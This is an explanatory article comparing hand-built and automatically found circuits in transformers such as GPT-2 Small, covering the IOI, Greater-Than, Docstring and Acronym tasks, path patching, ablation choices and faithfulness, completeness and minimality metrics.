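# Hand-built and automatically found circuits in transformers: how they compare in size and faithfulness

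## What is a circuit, and which part of finding one can be automated?

A circuit is a small part of a neural network's computation that researchers claim produces a particular behaviour. The term belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to work out step by step what trained networks compute. In work on language models, the network is nearly always a transformer, most often GPT-2 Small, a 117-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that is very small by present standards. Researchers found its first circuits by hand. They guessed how the model might solve a task, intervened on its internals and revised the guess. Since 2023, researchers have also had algorithms that take a model and a task and return a circuit. Both methods produce the same type of object, so researchers can compare the results to see which is better.

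### The model as a graph

A language model receives text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, for how likely it is to come next. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. The model computes the logits using a stack of layers with two kinds of component. An attention head copies information from one position in the text to a later one, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the information at a single position. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLPs.

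Every component adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream. As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, the stream at any depth is just the original representation of the text plus the outputs of all earlier layers, and no processing happens in the stream itself. One can therefore separate the sum into each head's contribution. A component in layer 9 also receives the contribution of layer 2 directly, whatever the layers between them have added, so every component has a connection to every component in a later layer.

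In the computational graph of a transformer, the nodes are the heads and MLPs, together with the input and the output, and an edge carries one node's output into a later node's input. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, defined a circuit as a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, prefer to define it operationally, as a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on the task. They add that under this definition the circuit depends on how one draws the graph, selects the edges and measures performance.

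Even a small model has a large graph. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, counted 32,923 edges in GPT-2 Small. They gave each head three separate inputs: the query and the key, which determine the positions it copies from, and the value, which determines what it copies. The architecture accounts for nearly all of these edges. A head input in the first layer has one possible source, the text; in the second layer it has 14, in the third 27, and so on. Adding up the layers, the MLPs and the output gives 32,491. The remaining 432 edges amount to three per head and are presumably links inside the heads. If each head has a single input instead, the same sum comes to about 11,600, so the number of edges depends partly on how finely one chooses to divide the model.

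### Switching parts off

The natural next word after "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" is "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. Wang and colleagues call the task of predicting this name indirect object identification (IOI). Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 Small scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

To find out which nodes matter, researchers compare this clean prompt with a corrupted one, a near-copy that lacks the feature that determines the answer. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) gives the example "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". The grammar is the same and a name is still the obvious continuation, but no name occurs twice, so neither Gary nor Nora is the correct answer.

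Ablation means running the model on the clean prompt while overwriting some internal signal with a value that carries no information about that prompt. If the preference for "Mary" collapses, the signal mattered. Node ablation overwrites a component's output for everything downstream, while edge ablation overwrites it for only one recipient. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, for example, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) altered what the layer 10 MLP contributes directly to the output, while layer 11 still received the original signal. A changed result under node ablation would not have shown whether the MLP affected the output directly or through layer 11.

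The same operation tests a whole circuit. One ablates everything outside it at once and looks at what the model still does.

There remains the choice of what to write in place of the original signal, and three answers are common.

- Zero ablation writes zeros. It is simple, but zero is an arbitrary value for a component that may never output anything near it. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy, and suggested that later nodes may rely on the average output of earlier ones as a constant.
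- Mean ablation writes the component's average over many prompts. It removes whatever varies among those prompts and keeps whatever they have in common, so the choice of prompts is important. Wang and colleagues took their averages over sentences with three different names. An average over IOI sentences would have preserved the fact that one name is a duplicate, which is part of the solution.
- Resample ablation writes the value that the component takes on another prompt, usually the corrupted twin. Conmy and colleagues preferred it, citing an argument that zeros and averages both push the model into internal states that no real text produces.

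Zero, mean and resample ablation test different things. Miller and colleagues point out that every IOI sentence calls for a name, and so does its corrupted version. Mean and resample ablation therefore leave the mechanism for predicting a name working, and the circuit only has to determine which name. Under zero ablation, the circuit also has to make the model predict a name in the first place.

The type of ablation can change which edges belong to a circuit. For example, a toy transformer computes what share of the preceding characters are x's, and one of its edges carries only the characters' positions. These positions are the same in clean and corrupted prompts, so resample ablation of this edge changes nothing and the edge is left out of the circuit. Zero ablation removes the position information, so the edge has to stay in. Smaller changes in method also matter. In *A Circuit for In-Context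 Learning* (2026), one test keeps a chosen set of heads and replaces the rest, and the results shift by up to a nat (a unit of log-probability) depending on which prompts supply the replacement values.

### Measuring the effect

Someone still has to choose how to measure the change in the output. One measure is logit difference, the score (logit) of the correct answer minus that of a chosen wrong one, here "Mary" minus "John". GPT-2 Small averages 3.56 on IOI. Since probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the logits, a gap of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

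Logit difference is easy to interpret, but it ignores every word except the two names being compared. If an ablation left "Mary" 3.56 above "John" but raised "the" far above both, the logit difference would not change. It also has no upper limit. On a set of IOI prompts where the full model's logit difference was 4.11, Conmy and colleagues found subgraphs that exceeded 15. Such a subgraph describes the model poorly because it favors the correct name more strongly than the model does.

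Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares the two complete probability distributions. Write P(t) for the probability that the full model gives to token t, and Q(t) for the probability that the circuit gives to it. Then

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(t) · log( P(t) / Q(t) ),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The value is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so a circuit cannot improve its result by overshooting. Nor does anyone have to nominate a wrong answer. The price is that KL divergence also penalises a circuit for changes among words that have nothing to do with the task. Conmy and colleagues judged it the least flawed of the measures they tried, though it served them less well on one of their tasks, Docstring.

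### Four recurring tasks

Most comparisons between hand-built and automatically found circuits use a few tasks for which a hand-built circuit already exists. IOI is the best known. In Greater-Than, from Hanna and colleagues, the model must complete a span of years with an end year later than the start year. In Docstring, a four-layer transformer without MLPs predicts the next argument in a Python function's documentation. In the Acronym task, from *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024), the model abbreviates three nouns. Unlike the other three tasks, this one requires an answer several tokens long.

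| Task | Clean prompt | Correct continuation | Corrupted prompt | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for | Mary | The same sentence with three different names | Logit difference |
| Greater-Than | The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17 | Any number above 32 | The war lasted from the year 1701 to the year 17 | Probability of all valid years minus that of all invalid ones |
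| Docstring | A function with the arguments files, obj, state, size, shape and option, and documentation that has just covered state and size | shape | The same layout with other argument names | Logit difference, or share of correct answers |
| Acronym | The Cane Knee Lender ( | CKL | The same phrase with some words or letters exchanged | Logit difference, against the best-scoring wrong letter |

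The tasks are deliberately narrow because a clearly defined behaviour is more likely to have a circuit that a person can understand. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) still uses two of them, IOI and Docstring, and scores its circuits by KL divergence.

### Three steps, one of them automated

Conmy and colleagues looked at how researchers had arrived at circuits like these and found a common procedure.

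1. Choose a behaviour, write a set of prompts that elicits it, and choose a measure of how well the model performs.
2. Choose how finely to divide the model, which fixes the graph.
3. Ablate nodes and edges over and over, usually working back from the output, and discard whatever the model can do without.

Researchers then go round again with slightly different prompts or a different graph until the explanation satisfies them.

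The first step takes a good deal of knowledge. For Greater-Than, Hanna and colleagues had to exclude from their prompts years that GPT-2 represents as a single token, such as 1700, because the model would never write them as "17" followed by "00". García-Carrasco and colleagues combined common nouns at random into phrases with rare acronyms, so that the model could not recall a familiar one such as CPU. They also used three corruptions, changing the current word, the earlier words or the letters already written, because each traces a different flow of information.

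The second step determines what anyone can find. Wang and colleagues treated each head at each token position as a separate node and did not intervene on the MLPs. Their IOI circuit has 26 heads, which is 18% of the heads in GPT-2 Small but only 1.1% of the head-position pairs. Conmy and colleagues included the MLPs and ignored positions, mostly to save computing time. Ignoring positions was a limitation on Docstring, where one head does two different jobs at two different positions in the prompt. Their search returned the head, but no search on that graph could have separated the jobs.

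Only the third step is automated. Conmy and colleagues' algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), goes through the graph from output to input and deletes each edge whose removal makes little difference to the chosen measure. A person still has to choose the prompts, the corruption, the measure, the graph and how small a difference counts as little. Conmy and colleagues claimed only partial success even at the third step: ACDC and the main rival they tested tended to miss components that lower the correct answer's score, and the results varied a great deal with the settings.

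Judging from how Bayat Makou and colleagues describe the two procedures, the more important difference is when interpretation happens. A person building a circuit finds a component, forms a view of what it does, and uses that view to decide where to look next. An algorithm scores edges, selects a subgraph and checks how well it performs, and people interpret the parts afterwards, if at all.

Comparing circuits' faithfulness scores makes sense only if we account for size, since the full model reproduces itself perfectly and a circuit can always raise its score by keeping more of the model. The last few points can take many more edges. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), an automated search on a conventionally trained model needed 4,000 edges to reach 90% faithfulness on IOI and 16,000 to reach 95%. Hand-built and automatically found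 circuits should therefore be compared at the same number of nodes or edges. If the automatically found circuit reproduces the model better at that size, it may be a better explanation of what the model does, or only a subgraph that scores well on the test.

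## How do researchers build a circuit by hand?

Wang and colleagues built the IOI circuit backwards. They looked first for the heads that write the answer, then for the inputs that determine where those heads attend, and then for the source of those inputs. At each stage, they measured which heads influence the part of the circuit they already had, then ran separate experiments to work out what the new heads do. They found 26 heads and sorted them into seven classes.

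### The algorithm one would expect

A person who has to finish "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" could follow a simple rule:

1. Find all the names: John, Mary, John.
2. Cross out the name that occurs twice.
3. Say the name that is left.

Wang and colleagues describe the model's method in these terms, with one major class of heads for each step. But the rule does not specify how an attention head could cross out a name, or how many heads the job takes. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2026) trained small models on this task alone, and one with two layers and one head per layer performed about as well as a model with several heads. GPT-2 Small, which learned the task as a by-product of predicting ordinary text, uses many more heads. Researchers could not have deduced its circuit from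 the task, so they had to search for it.

### Path patching

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate a head's direct effect from its effect through later heads. The method measures the effect of one head (the sender) on one chosen destination (the receiver). It requires a clean prompt, a corrupted version of that prompt, and four runs of the model.

1. Run the model on each prompt and store the output of every head.
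2. Run it on the clean prompt again. Hold every head at its stored clean output, except the sender, which gets its output from the corrupted prompt. Record what now arrives at the receiver.
3. Run the clean prompt a last time, overwrite the receiver's input with the recorded value, and let everything after the receiver respond.

The path's importance is the change in logit difference between the untouched model and the last run, averaged over more than 200 pairs of prompts. A large drop means the path carried information in favour of "Mary". Step 2 holds the other heads fixed, which blocks every route through them. The MLPs can still change, so a "direct" path may run through an MLP.

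### From the answer back to the repeated name

The model's prediction comes from the last position in the text, here the word "for". Wang and colleagues patched the path from each head at that position to the output, and only a few heads in the last layers had much effect. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer first, then head, both counted from zero) sharply lowered the logit difference.

These three heads attend mainly to "Mary", with an average attention probability of 0.59. Wang and colleagues tested in two ways whether the heads copy whichever name they attend to. First, they found that over 500 samples, the more a head attended to a name, the more its output raised that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81. Second, they applied each head's weights to the model's internal representation of a name, as if the head attended to nothing else, and checked whether that name was among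 the five highest logits. It was more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They called these heads name movers.

The same search also found two heads, 10.7 and 11.10, with the opposite effect. Patching them raised the logit difference, so they normally make "Mary" less likely. They attend to names as the name movers do, but lower the logit of the name they attend to. When Wang and colleagues reversed the sign of the heads' output, the copying test succeeded 98% of the time, against 12% for an average head. The three-step rule doesn't require these negative heads. Wang and colleagues speculated that they make the model's predictions less confident, since a confident mistake adds a large loss in training.

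Next, Wang and colleagues had to explain why the name movers attend to Mary and not to John. A head takes input through its values, keys and query, and they set aside the first two by argument. The values seemed only to carry the names. The key at "Mary" comes from early in the sentence, before John's name is repeated, so it probably holds little information relevant to the task. That left the query, which the head forms at the last word.

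Wang and colleagues used path patching into the name movers' queries to find four heads in layers 7 and 8. When they patched all four at once, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". They called the four S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject of the sentence, "John".

The S-inhibition heads attend from the last word to the second "John", and they could be passing on either of two messages: avoid this name, or avoid the place where this name first stood. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues made six sets of sentences. The name signal was original, random or reversed, and the position signal was original or reversed. They patched the outputs of the four heads from each set, and the results came close to a simple sum:

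logit difference ≈ 2.31 · P + 0.99 · N

P is 1 if the position signal is original and −1 if it is reversed. N is 1, 0 or −1 for an original, random or reversed name. The mean error is 7% of the normal logit difference. With both signals reversed, the measured logit difference was −3.16, so the model favoured John almost as strongly as it normally favours Mary. The position signal matters more than twice as much as the name signal. The model suppresses the repeated name mostly by passing along its position, which would be hard to guess from the task alone.

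The S-inhibition heads do not attend to the first "John", yet their output depends on its position. Some earlier head must therefore move that information to the second "John". Path patching into the S-inhibition heads' values gave four candidates. Two attend from the second "John" back to the first, and Wang and colleagues called them duplicate token heads. The other two attend to "and", the word after the first "John".

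This odd attention pattern is typical of induction heads, which researchers already knew about. When a text contains A B and later A again, an induction head attends from the second A to B and makes B more likely to be predicted next. It can find B only if the position of B already carries the information that A came before it. A previous token head supplies this by copying information about each word to the position after it. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for previous token heads by patching into the induction heads' keys, and found two.

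They checked the labels outside the task by giving the model 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 tokens. The two duplicate token heads were among the three heads that attended most to the earlier copy of the current token. The two induction heads were among the five that attended most to the token after that copy, and the two previous token heads ranked highest for attention to the token just before the current one. These tests are good evidence for the labels because the random text contains no names or grammar. They also searched through the keys of the S-inhibition heads and added three heads with similar but less focused attention. One of these, 0.10, did not act as a duplicate token head on the random text.

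### The heads that nobody was looking for

Most classes had several members, so Wang and colleagues wondered whether they had missed others that did the same job. They ablated all three name movers at once. This should have ruined the answer if their account was complete, but the logit difference fell by only 5%.

When Wang and colleagues repeated the path patching on the damaged model, they found that other heads had taken over. They kept the eight that had an effect above 2% and belonged to no other class, a choice they call arbitrary, and named them backup name movers. Only four of the eight resemble name movers when the model is intact. Two copy both names equally, and two attend mainly to "John". The ablation also changed the negative heads, and head 10.7 even began to favour Mary. Wang and colleagues suggested, but did not test, that the model was robust to such losses because it was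 trained with dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network.

The full circuit of Wang and colleagues, with the example sentence filled in, looks like this:

| Class | Heads | Attends from | Attends to | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Last word | Mary | Copies the name to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Last word | Mary | Lowers the score of the name |
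| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Last word | Second John | Turns the name movers away from John |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Second John | First John | Signals the repetition and its position |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Second John | Word after the first John | Gives the same signal by another route |
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Word after the first John | First John | Lets the induction heads find that word |
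| Backup name mover | 9.0 and 9.7; 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10; 11.2 and 11.9 | Last word | Varies | Copies Mary when the name movers are gone |

### Where prior knowledge enters

The researchers' knowledge shaped this circuit before they measured anything. Wang and colleagues wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them with common first names, places and objects, each a single token long, so that the words line up across sentences. They used both orders of the two names so that the model couldn't get the answer right by always choosing the name in one position.

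The choice of corrupted prompts matters too, since patching misses any head that does the same thing on the clean and corrupted prompts. In an appendix, Hanna and colleagues say that a good corrupted prompt should be the same length as the clean one, differ from it in one or two tokens, and belong to the same type of task, so that it activates the same circuit with different content. They also warn that the choice of prompts in effect defines the phenomenon under study.

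The researchers chose which token positions to examine based on their understanding of the sentence. Wang and colleagues looked for name movers only at the last word, and for the source of the position signal only at the second "John". The words fall in different places in different templates, so they also had to compute the averages for mean ablation separately for each template. These decisions make the search manageable and the result readable, but they also make the search incomplete.

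Wang and colleagues also decided when to stop. Ablating any single MLP after the first did little damage, but ablating all the later MLPs together lowered the logit difference to −1.1, meaning the model preferred John. Those MLPs therefore do something necessary for the task that the circuit does not explain. Wang and colleagues also skipped some checks on the duplicate token and induction heads for lack of time, and in 2022 they could not say why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do.

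### Greater-Than: a circuit centred on MLPs

Hanna and colleagues used path patching but treated the MLPs as nodes, which suited their task because comparing two numbers takes more than copying. On the corrupted prompt, where the war starts in 1701, a component that normally raises scores only for years after 1732 also raises them for wrong answers such as 1710.

Hanna and colleagues patched the direct paths to the output and identified the MLPs in layers 8 to 11 and one head, 9.1. An MLP cannot access the start year from earlier in the sentence, so some heads had to move it. To find them, the researchers patched through each MLP in turn, from layer 11 down to layer 8. The upper MLPs depended mostly on the ones below them. MLP 9 depended on head 9.1, and MLP 8 on six heads in layers 5 to 8. The circuit therefore has four MLPs and seven heads.

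They used the logit lens to see what these parts contribute. It converts a component's output into logits as if it were the model's final output. The heads they examined this way favour the start year. MLPs 9 and 10 favour all the years after it, and MLP 11 favours roughly the next fifty. MLP 8 shows no such pattern because it acts mainly through later MLPs. Blocking its direct path to the output reduced performance by 14%, while blocking its paths through later MLPs reduced it by 39%.

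Two of the seven heads, 5.5 and 6.9, are induction heads in the IOI circuit. Induction heads would be useful here because the prompt ends in "17", so they would attend to the token that followed "17" earlier in the sentence, which is the start year. This match between two separate investigations supports both.

Hanna and colleagues assumed that the heads always attend to the start year, so they did not trace what shapes the queries. The assumption is only roughly true, because the strength of the attention varies with the year, and corrupting the queries and keys together reduced the circuit's performance by 15%. They also reported no conclusive answer about how the MLPs compare numbers. A two-dimensional plot of the MLPs' inputs showed the years in order around a curve, which suggested a possible mechanism, but removing those dimensions hardly changed performance.

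The researchers also found a narrower ability than the circuit's name, "greater-than", suggests. The components do this on prompts like the ones the researchers wrote, but they don't compare numbers correctly in general. For prompts like "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", the model should choose a smaller number, but it used the same circuit and chose larger ones. For "1732 is smaller than 17", it repeated 32 and relied on other components, although the circuit could have solved the problem.

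### Docstring: prompts that select one algorithm

Stefan Heimersheim and Jett Janiak built the Docstring circuit in 2023. They chose the task because their four-layer model could do it and a similar three-layer model could not.

The model could use several algorithms for this task. In the earlier example (files, obj, state, size, shape, option), the documentation has just covered state and size. The model could match "size" to its place in the definition and take the next argument, "shape". It could count lines and give the third argument on the third line of the documentation. Or it could suppress the arguments already covered and prefer the earliest of the rest. Heimersheim and Janiak concluded that the model both matches and counts to some degree. To study matching, they added extra arguments such as "files" and "obj", which make the other methods give wrong answers. The model's accuracy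 fell from about 75% to 56%. Their circuit describes matching because they designed the prompts so that only matching would work.

They then separately corrupted the answer in the definition, the arguments before it, and the arguments in the documentation. Two heads in the last layer, 3.0 and 3.6, copy the answer to the output, much as name movers do. One chain of heads carries information about "size" to the position of "shape" in the definition. Another, built around an induction head, carries "size" from the documentation to the end of the prompt. Head 1.4 belongs to both chains. The two copying heads find the answer where the information from the two chains matches.

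The induction mechanism requires a previous token head, but the main experiments didn't reveal one because its output was the same in the clean and corrupted prompts. Heimersheim and Janiak already knew that this head had to exist, so they ran an extra experiment and identified head 0.2 as the likely candidate. A badly chosen corruption misled them for a while. They had replaced the keyword "param" with "arg" as if the two were equivalent, but the model treats "param" specially.

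The researchers stopped at eight heads whose roles they could mostly describe. Accuracy with these heads alone was 42%, compared with 17% for guessing and 56% for the full model. Adding heads 1.0, 0.1 and 2.3 closed the gap, raising accuracy to 58%, but the explanation does not include those three heads. It also does not explain why removing heads 0.0 and 2.2 from the full model raised its accuracy to 72%.

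The researchers' overall tests were also less detailed than the circuits they found. *Docstring official*, a documentation page for code that reproduces the docstring circuit, notes that Heimersheim and Janiak found specific edges but measured performance by patching whole heads. Miller and colleagues point out the same mismatch in the IOI circuit, where Wang and colleagues traced paths but tested nodes. In both cases, the evidence for the specific connections comes from the individual patching experiments, because the overall test did not check them.

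### Acronym: a borrowed hypothesis

García-Carrasco and colleagues patched the MLPs, found them irrelevant, and left them out of the circuit. They had expected this because the task mostly consists of moving letters between positions. When they changed the word whose initial the model has to predict, four heads stood out (8.11, 9.9, 10.10 and 11.4). These heads, called letter movers, attend from the end of the prompt to that word's capital letter and copy it.

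The weights confirm the copying only when researchers consider the four heads together. For each capital letter that a head could attend to, García-Carrasco and colleagues computed which letters the head would favour. Head 8.11 alone showed only a faint preference for the same letter, but the sum over all four heads showed a clear preference for it.

Changing the earlier words had a weaker effect, spread over many heads. The longer route through these words is partly redundant because the model can get the previous initial more easily from the letter it has just written. García-Carrasco and colleagues included three heads from this route that attend roughly one token back, and a fourth, 5.8, which helps carry the information to the end of the prompt. These bring the circuit to eight heads, five of which (2.2, 4.11, 5.8, 9.9 and 10.10) also belong to the IOI circuit.

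When predicting the first letter, the model has no earlier letter to guide it, so it must identify the first word some other way. Position embeddings are vectors that mark each token's place in the text, but swapping them between the first and third words made almost no difference. García-Carrasco and colleagues then tried an idea from the Docstring circuit. When a head spreads its attention over all the tokens so far, the share that goes to the start of the text shrinks at later positions, so that share can indicate position. When they swapped these shares between the two words, along with the position embeddings, head 8.11's attention moved on average from the first word's initial to the third's. None of their three corruptions could have revealed this, because they change words and letters but not the order of positions.

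In the same experiment, altering some heads improved the prediction. García-Carrasco and colleagues suspected that these heads resemble the negative name movers, and left them for later work. Their method gave them little reason to include such heads. They started with every head ablated and added heads until the logit difference matched the full model's, which took eight heads. Adding a head that lowers the correct letter's score would have reduced the logit difference.

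### When a guess helps, and when it ends the search too early

In these cases the most useful guesses came from knowledge of transformers. For any task, an MLP cannot read an earlier position, and an induction head needs a previous token head. Researchers used such facts to decide what kind of component to look for next, and in Docstring this led them to a head that the main patching experiments had missed. Guesses about the task itself are riskier because several algorithms can give the same answers, and the choice of prompts can determine which one researchers find, as the Docstring prompts show.

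A guess about how a model does a task is somewhat more credible if it predicts new behaviour. If GPT-2 Small solves IOI by detecting the repeated name, then repeating the other name as well should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause. The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. This supports the central claim about duplicate detection, though not every detail of the circuit. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit. The S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which their account does not cover.

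A smaller circuit that Wang and colleagues assembled for comparison shows the danger of stopping early. It contains the name movers, the S-inhibition heads, the previous token heads, and two each of the duplicate token and induction heads. These 13 heads are enough for the three-step explanation, and they matched the model's logit difference about as well as all 26 did. A researcher could have published at that point and missed the negative and backup heads. Wang and colleagues knew of the negative heads because they had measured every head's effect on the output, whether positive or negative. They found the backup heads only because they ablated the name movers after they could already explain the answer.

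## How is a circuit's performance measured against the full model's?

The 13-head and 26-head IOI circuits both came close to the full model's performance, but researchers differ in which outputs they compare and how they average over prompts. A circuit that looks nearly perfect on one measure can look poor on another.

### Four ways to score a circuit

In the formulas below, M is the full model, C is the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. The letter m stands for performance on the task, such as the average logit difference.

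The simplest score is the share of the logit difference that the circuit recovers:

logit difference recovered = m(C) / m(M) × 100%

At 100%, the circuit favours the right name as strongly as the model does. At 0%, it favours neither name, and below 0% it favours the wrong one.

This ratio treats a logit difference of zero as total failure. That is reasonable for IOI, because a model that cannot tell which name is repeated has no reason to prefer either. On other tasks the corrupted prompt has a different correct answer, so full ablation pushes the score below zero. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, studied several such tasks. In one, the clean prompt "The keys on the cabinet" calls for "are" and the corrupted prompt "The key on the cabinet" calls for "is". They used a score that starts from the fully ablated model:

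normalised score = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Suppose the full model scores 4, the fully ablated model −4 and the circuit 2. The simple ratio is 50%, but the normalised score is 75%, because the circuit covers six of the eight points between the ablated model and the full model. The fully ablated score, m(∅), also depends on the type of ablation. With resample ablation, it is the model's score on the corrupted prompts. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses the same formula with mean ablation, where m(∅) is the score with every component set to its average. Researchers call all of these numbers "faithfulness", so percentages from two papers may not be comparable.

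KL divergence needs no floor, since a perfect match always scores zero. Researchers usually average it over prompts.

Answer agreement ignores probabilities and looks only at the top answer:

answer agreement = (prompts on which C and M give the same answer) / (all prompts)

Accuracy compares a circuit's output with the correct answer, not with the full model's output. *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer* (Heimersheim and Janiak, 2023) reports 58% accuracy for the 11-head version of the Docstring circuit and 56% for the model. Despite these similar scores, the circuit and the model may succeed on different prompts, and in principle both could be right on as few as 14% of the prompts.

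### Why a score above 100% is a mismatch

Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 and the circuit's is 3 on one IOI prompt, and the model's is 0.5 and the circuit's is 1.5 on another. The probabilities in the table are calculated as if the two names were the only possible answers.

| | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit / model | Model's probability of the right name | Circuit's probability of the right name |
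|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4 | 3 | 75% | 98% | 95% |
| Prompt 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 300% | 62% | 82% |
| Average | 2.25 | 2.25 | 187.5% | 80% | 89% |

If we average the logit differences before dividing, the circuit recovers exactly 100%, even though its logit difference doesn't match the model's on either prompt. Dividing first and then averaging gives 187.5%. Answer agreement is 100%, because the circuit and the model both give the right name the higher logit on each prompt. KL divergence is about 0.01 on the first prompt and 0.10 on the second. The second value is larger because a gap of one logit changes a probability near 62% much more than one near 98%.

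The score of 300% on the second prompt is a poor result because the circuit is meant to reproduce the model, which is unsure here, not to solve the task. Something the circuit lacks, perhaps a negative head, keeps the model's preference for the right name weak. By the logit difference, a circuit at 150% is as far from the model as one at 50%. Overshooting on some prompts can also hide undershooting on others, which is how the example gets its 100%.

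Even a circuit that scores 100% may be missing important parts. One task in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* was to name the category a word belongs to, such as gems for diamonds. An automatically found circuit fully matched the model's performance on this task, but circuits based on direct measurements of each edge did not. Hanna and colleagues warned that the search might have left out important heads that lower the correct answer's score.

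Hanna and colleagues tested the Greater-Than circuit on 10,000 sentences, and it scored lower than the full model on one measure and higher on another. The model gave valid end years 81.7 percentage points more probability than invalid ones, and the circuit gave them 72.7 points more, or about 89% of the model's figure. The second measure was how sharply the probabilities change at the start year, calculated as the probability of the year just after it minus that of the year just before it. This difference was 6 points for the model and 8 for the circuit.

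### How the IOI circuit did on three tests

Wang and colleagues tested their circuit for faithfulness, completeness and minimality. They measured faithfulness as |F(M) − F(C)|, the gap between the full model's average logit difference and the circuit's. The gap was 0.46, so the circuit recovered 87% of the model's logit difference of 3.56. The 13-head circuit had a gap of only 0.1, so it was more faithful by this measure even though it was less complete.

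Completeness means that the circuit contains all the nodes the model uses for the task. Faithfulness can't establish this. Suppose a model contains two identical mechanisms and either one is enough to produce the answer. A circuit with just one of them is perfectly faithful but omits half of what the model does. Wang and colleagues therefore remove the same set of nodes K from both the circuit and the model and compare what is left:

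incompleteness score = |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

The score should be small for every K inside the circuit. If K is the only mechanism the circuit includes, removing it leaves the circuit without a working mechanism while the model still works, so the score is large. Removing the name movers similarly tests whether the circuit is missing backup heads.

A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test, so Wang and colleagues sampled them in three ways. They picked random subsets, removed whole classes of heads, and built sets one node at a time to maximize the incompleteness score. The circuit passed the first two tests. On the third, the score reached 3.09, which is 87% of the model's normal logit difference (the match with the faithfulness figure is a coincidence). The high-scoring sets mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues usually could not interpret them. The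 13-head circuit did worse on the first two tests and about as badly on the third. So the additional heads make the circuit more robust to the removals a researcher would think of trying, but the 26-head circuit is still badly wrong for some others.

Minimality means that the circuit has no irrelevant nodes. Removing one node at a time would make a backup head look useless, since it matters only when the name movers are gone. For each node v, Wang and colleagues therefore look for some set K whose removal reveals v's contribution:

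minimality score = |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)|

Every head in the circuit changed the logit difference by at least 1% of the full model's value, or about 0.04. This is a low threshold, especially because the researchers could choose a favourable K for each head. They acknowledged that some heads contribute little.

*An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* showed that these definitions can give odd results. In one of its toy models, node A does the whole task, while two other nodes always output +1 and −1, which cancel. Removing either constant node ruins the output, but removing both changes nothing. All three nodes pass the minimality test, although A alone does just as well. If we merge the two constant nodes into one, the same circuit fails the test. The example relies on zero ablation, since mean ablation would leave the constants as they were. The paper's other objection, which applies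 to any ablation, is that the completeness test only removes nodes from the circuit and never checks whether adding one would improve it.

Niels and Iván also note that a complete circuit in this sense must include every backup head, even if none of them does anything while the model is intact. They consider this choice debatable. The backup heads are unnecessary if the explanation only has to cover the normal run, but essential if it has to predict what happens when someone edits or damages the model.

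The completeness test also takes a lot of computation, and Hanna and colleagues say in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* that it is unclear how to choose sensible sets to remove. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* defines completeness by a simpler test, which ablates the circuit and checks whether the model does as badly as when everything is ablated. This would expose the missing half in the example of two identical mechanisms. Hanna and colleagues had already run a similar test on Greater-Than in 2023. When they corrupted the circuit and left everything else intact, the probability difference fell from 81.7 to −36.6 percentage points, so the rest of the model could not do the task alone. The simpler test needs only one experiment and no search, but it does not compare the circuit with the model when both are partly damaged.

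### Six choices behind every score

All these numbers depend on how the researchers ablated the model. Miller and colleagues listed six choices that define an ablation experiment and found that no two of seven earlier studies had made the same six choices. The table shows the options and how researchers tested the three hand-built circuits as a whole.

| Choice | Main options | IOI | Docstring | Greater-Than |
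|---|---|---|---|---|
| How finely to divide the model | Layers, heads and MLPs, or smaller units such as neurons | Heads | Heads | Heads and MLPs |
| What to ablate | Nodes, edges, or paths through several nodes | Nodes | Nodes | Paths |
| Replacement value | Zeros, noise, a mean, or the value from another prompt | Mean | Another prompt | Another prompt |
| Token positions | All positions, or only those named in the circuit | Named positions | All | All |
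| Direction | Corrupt a clean run, or restore a corrupted one | Corrupt | Corrupt | Corrupt |
| Which part to change | The circuit, or everything else | Everything else | Everything else | Everything else |

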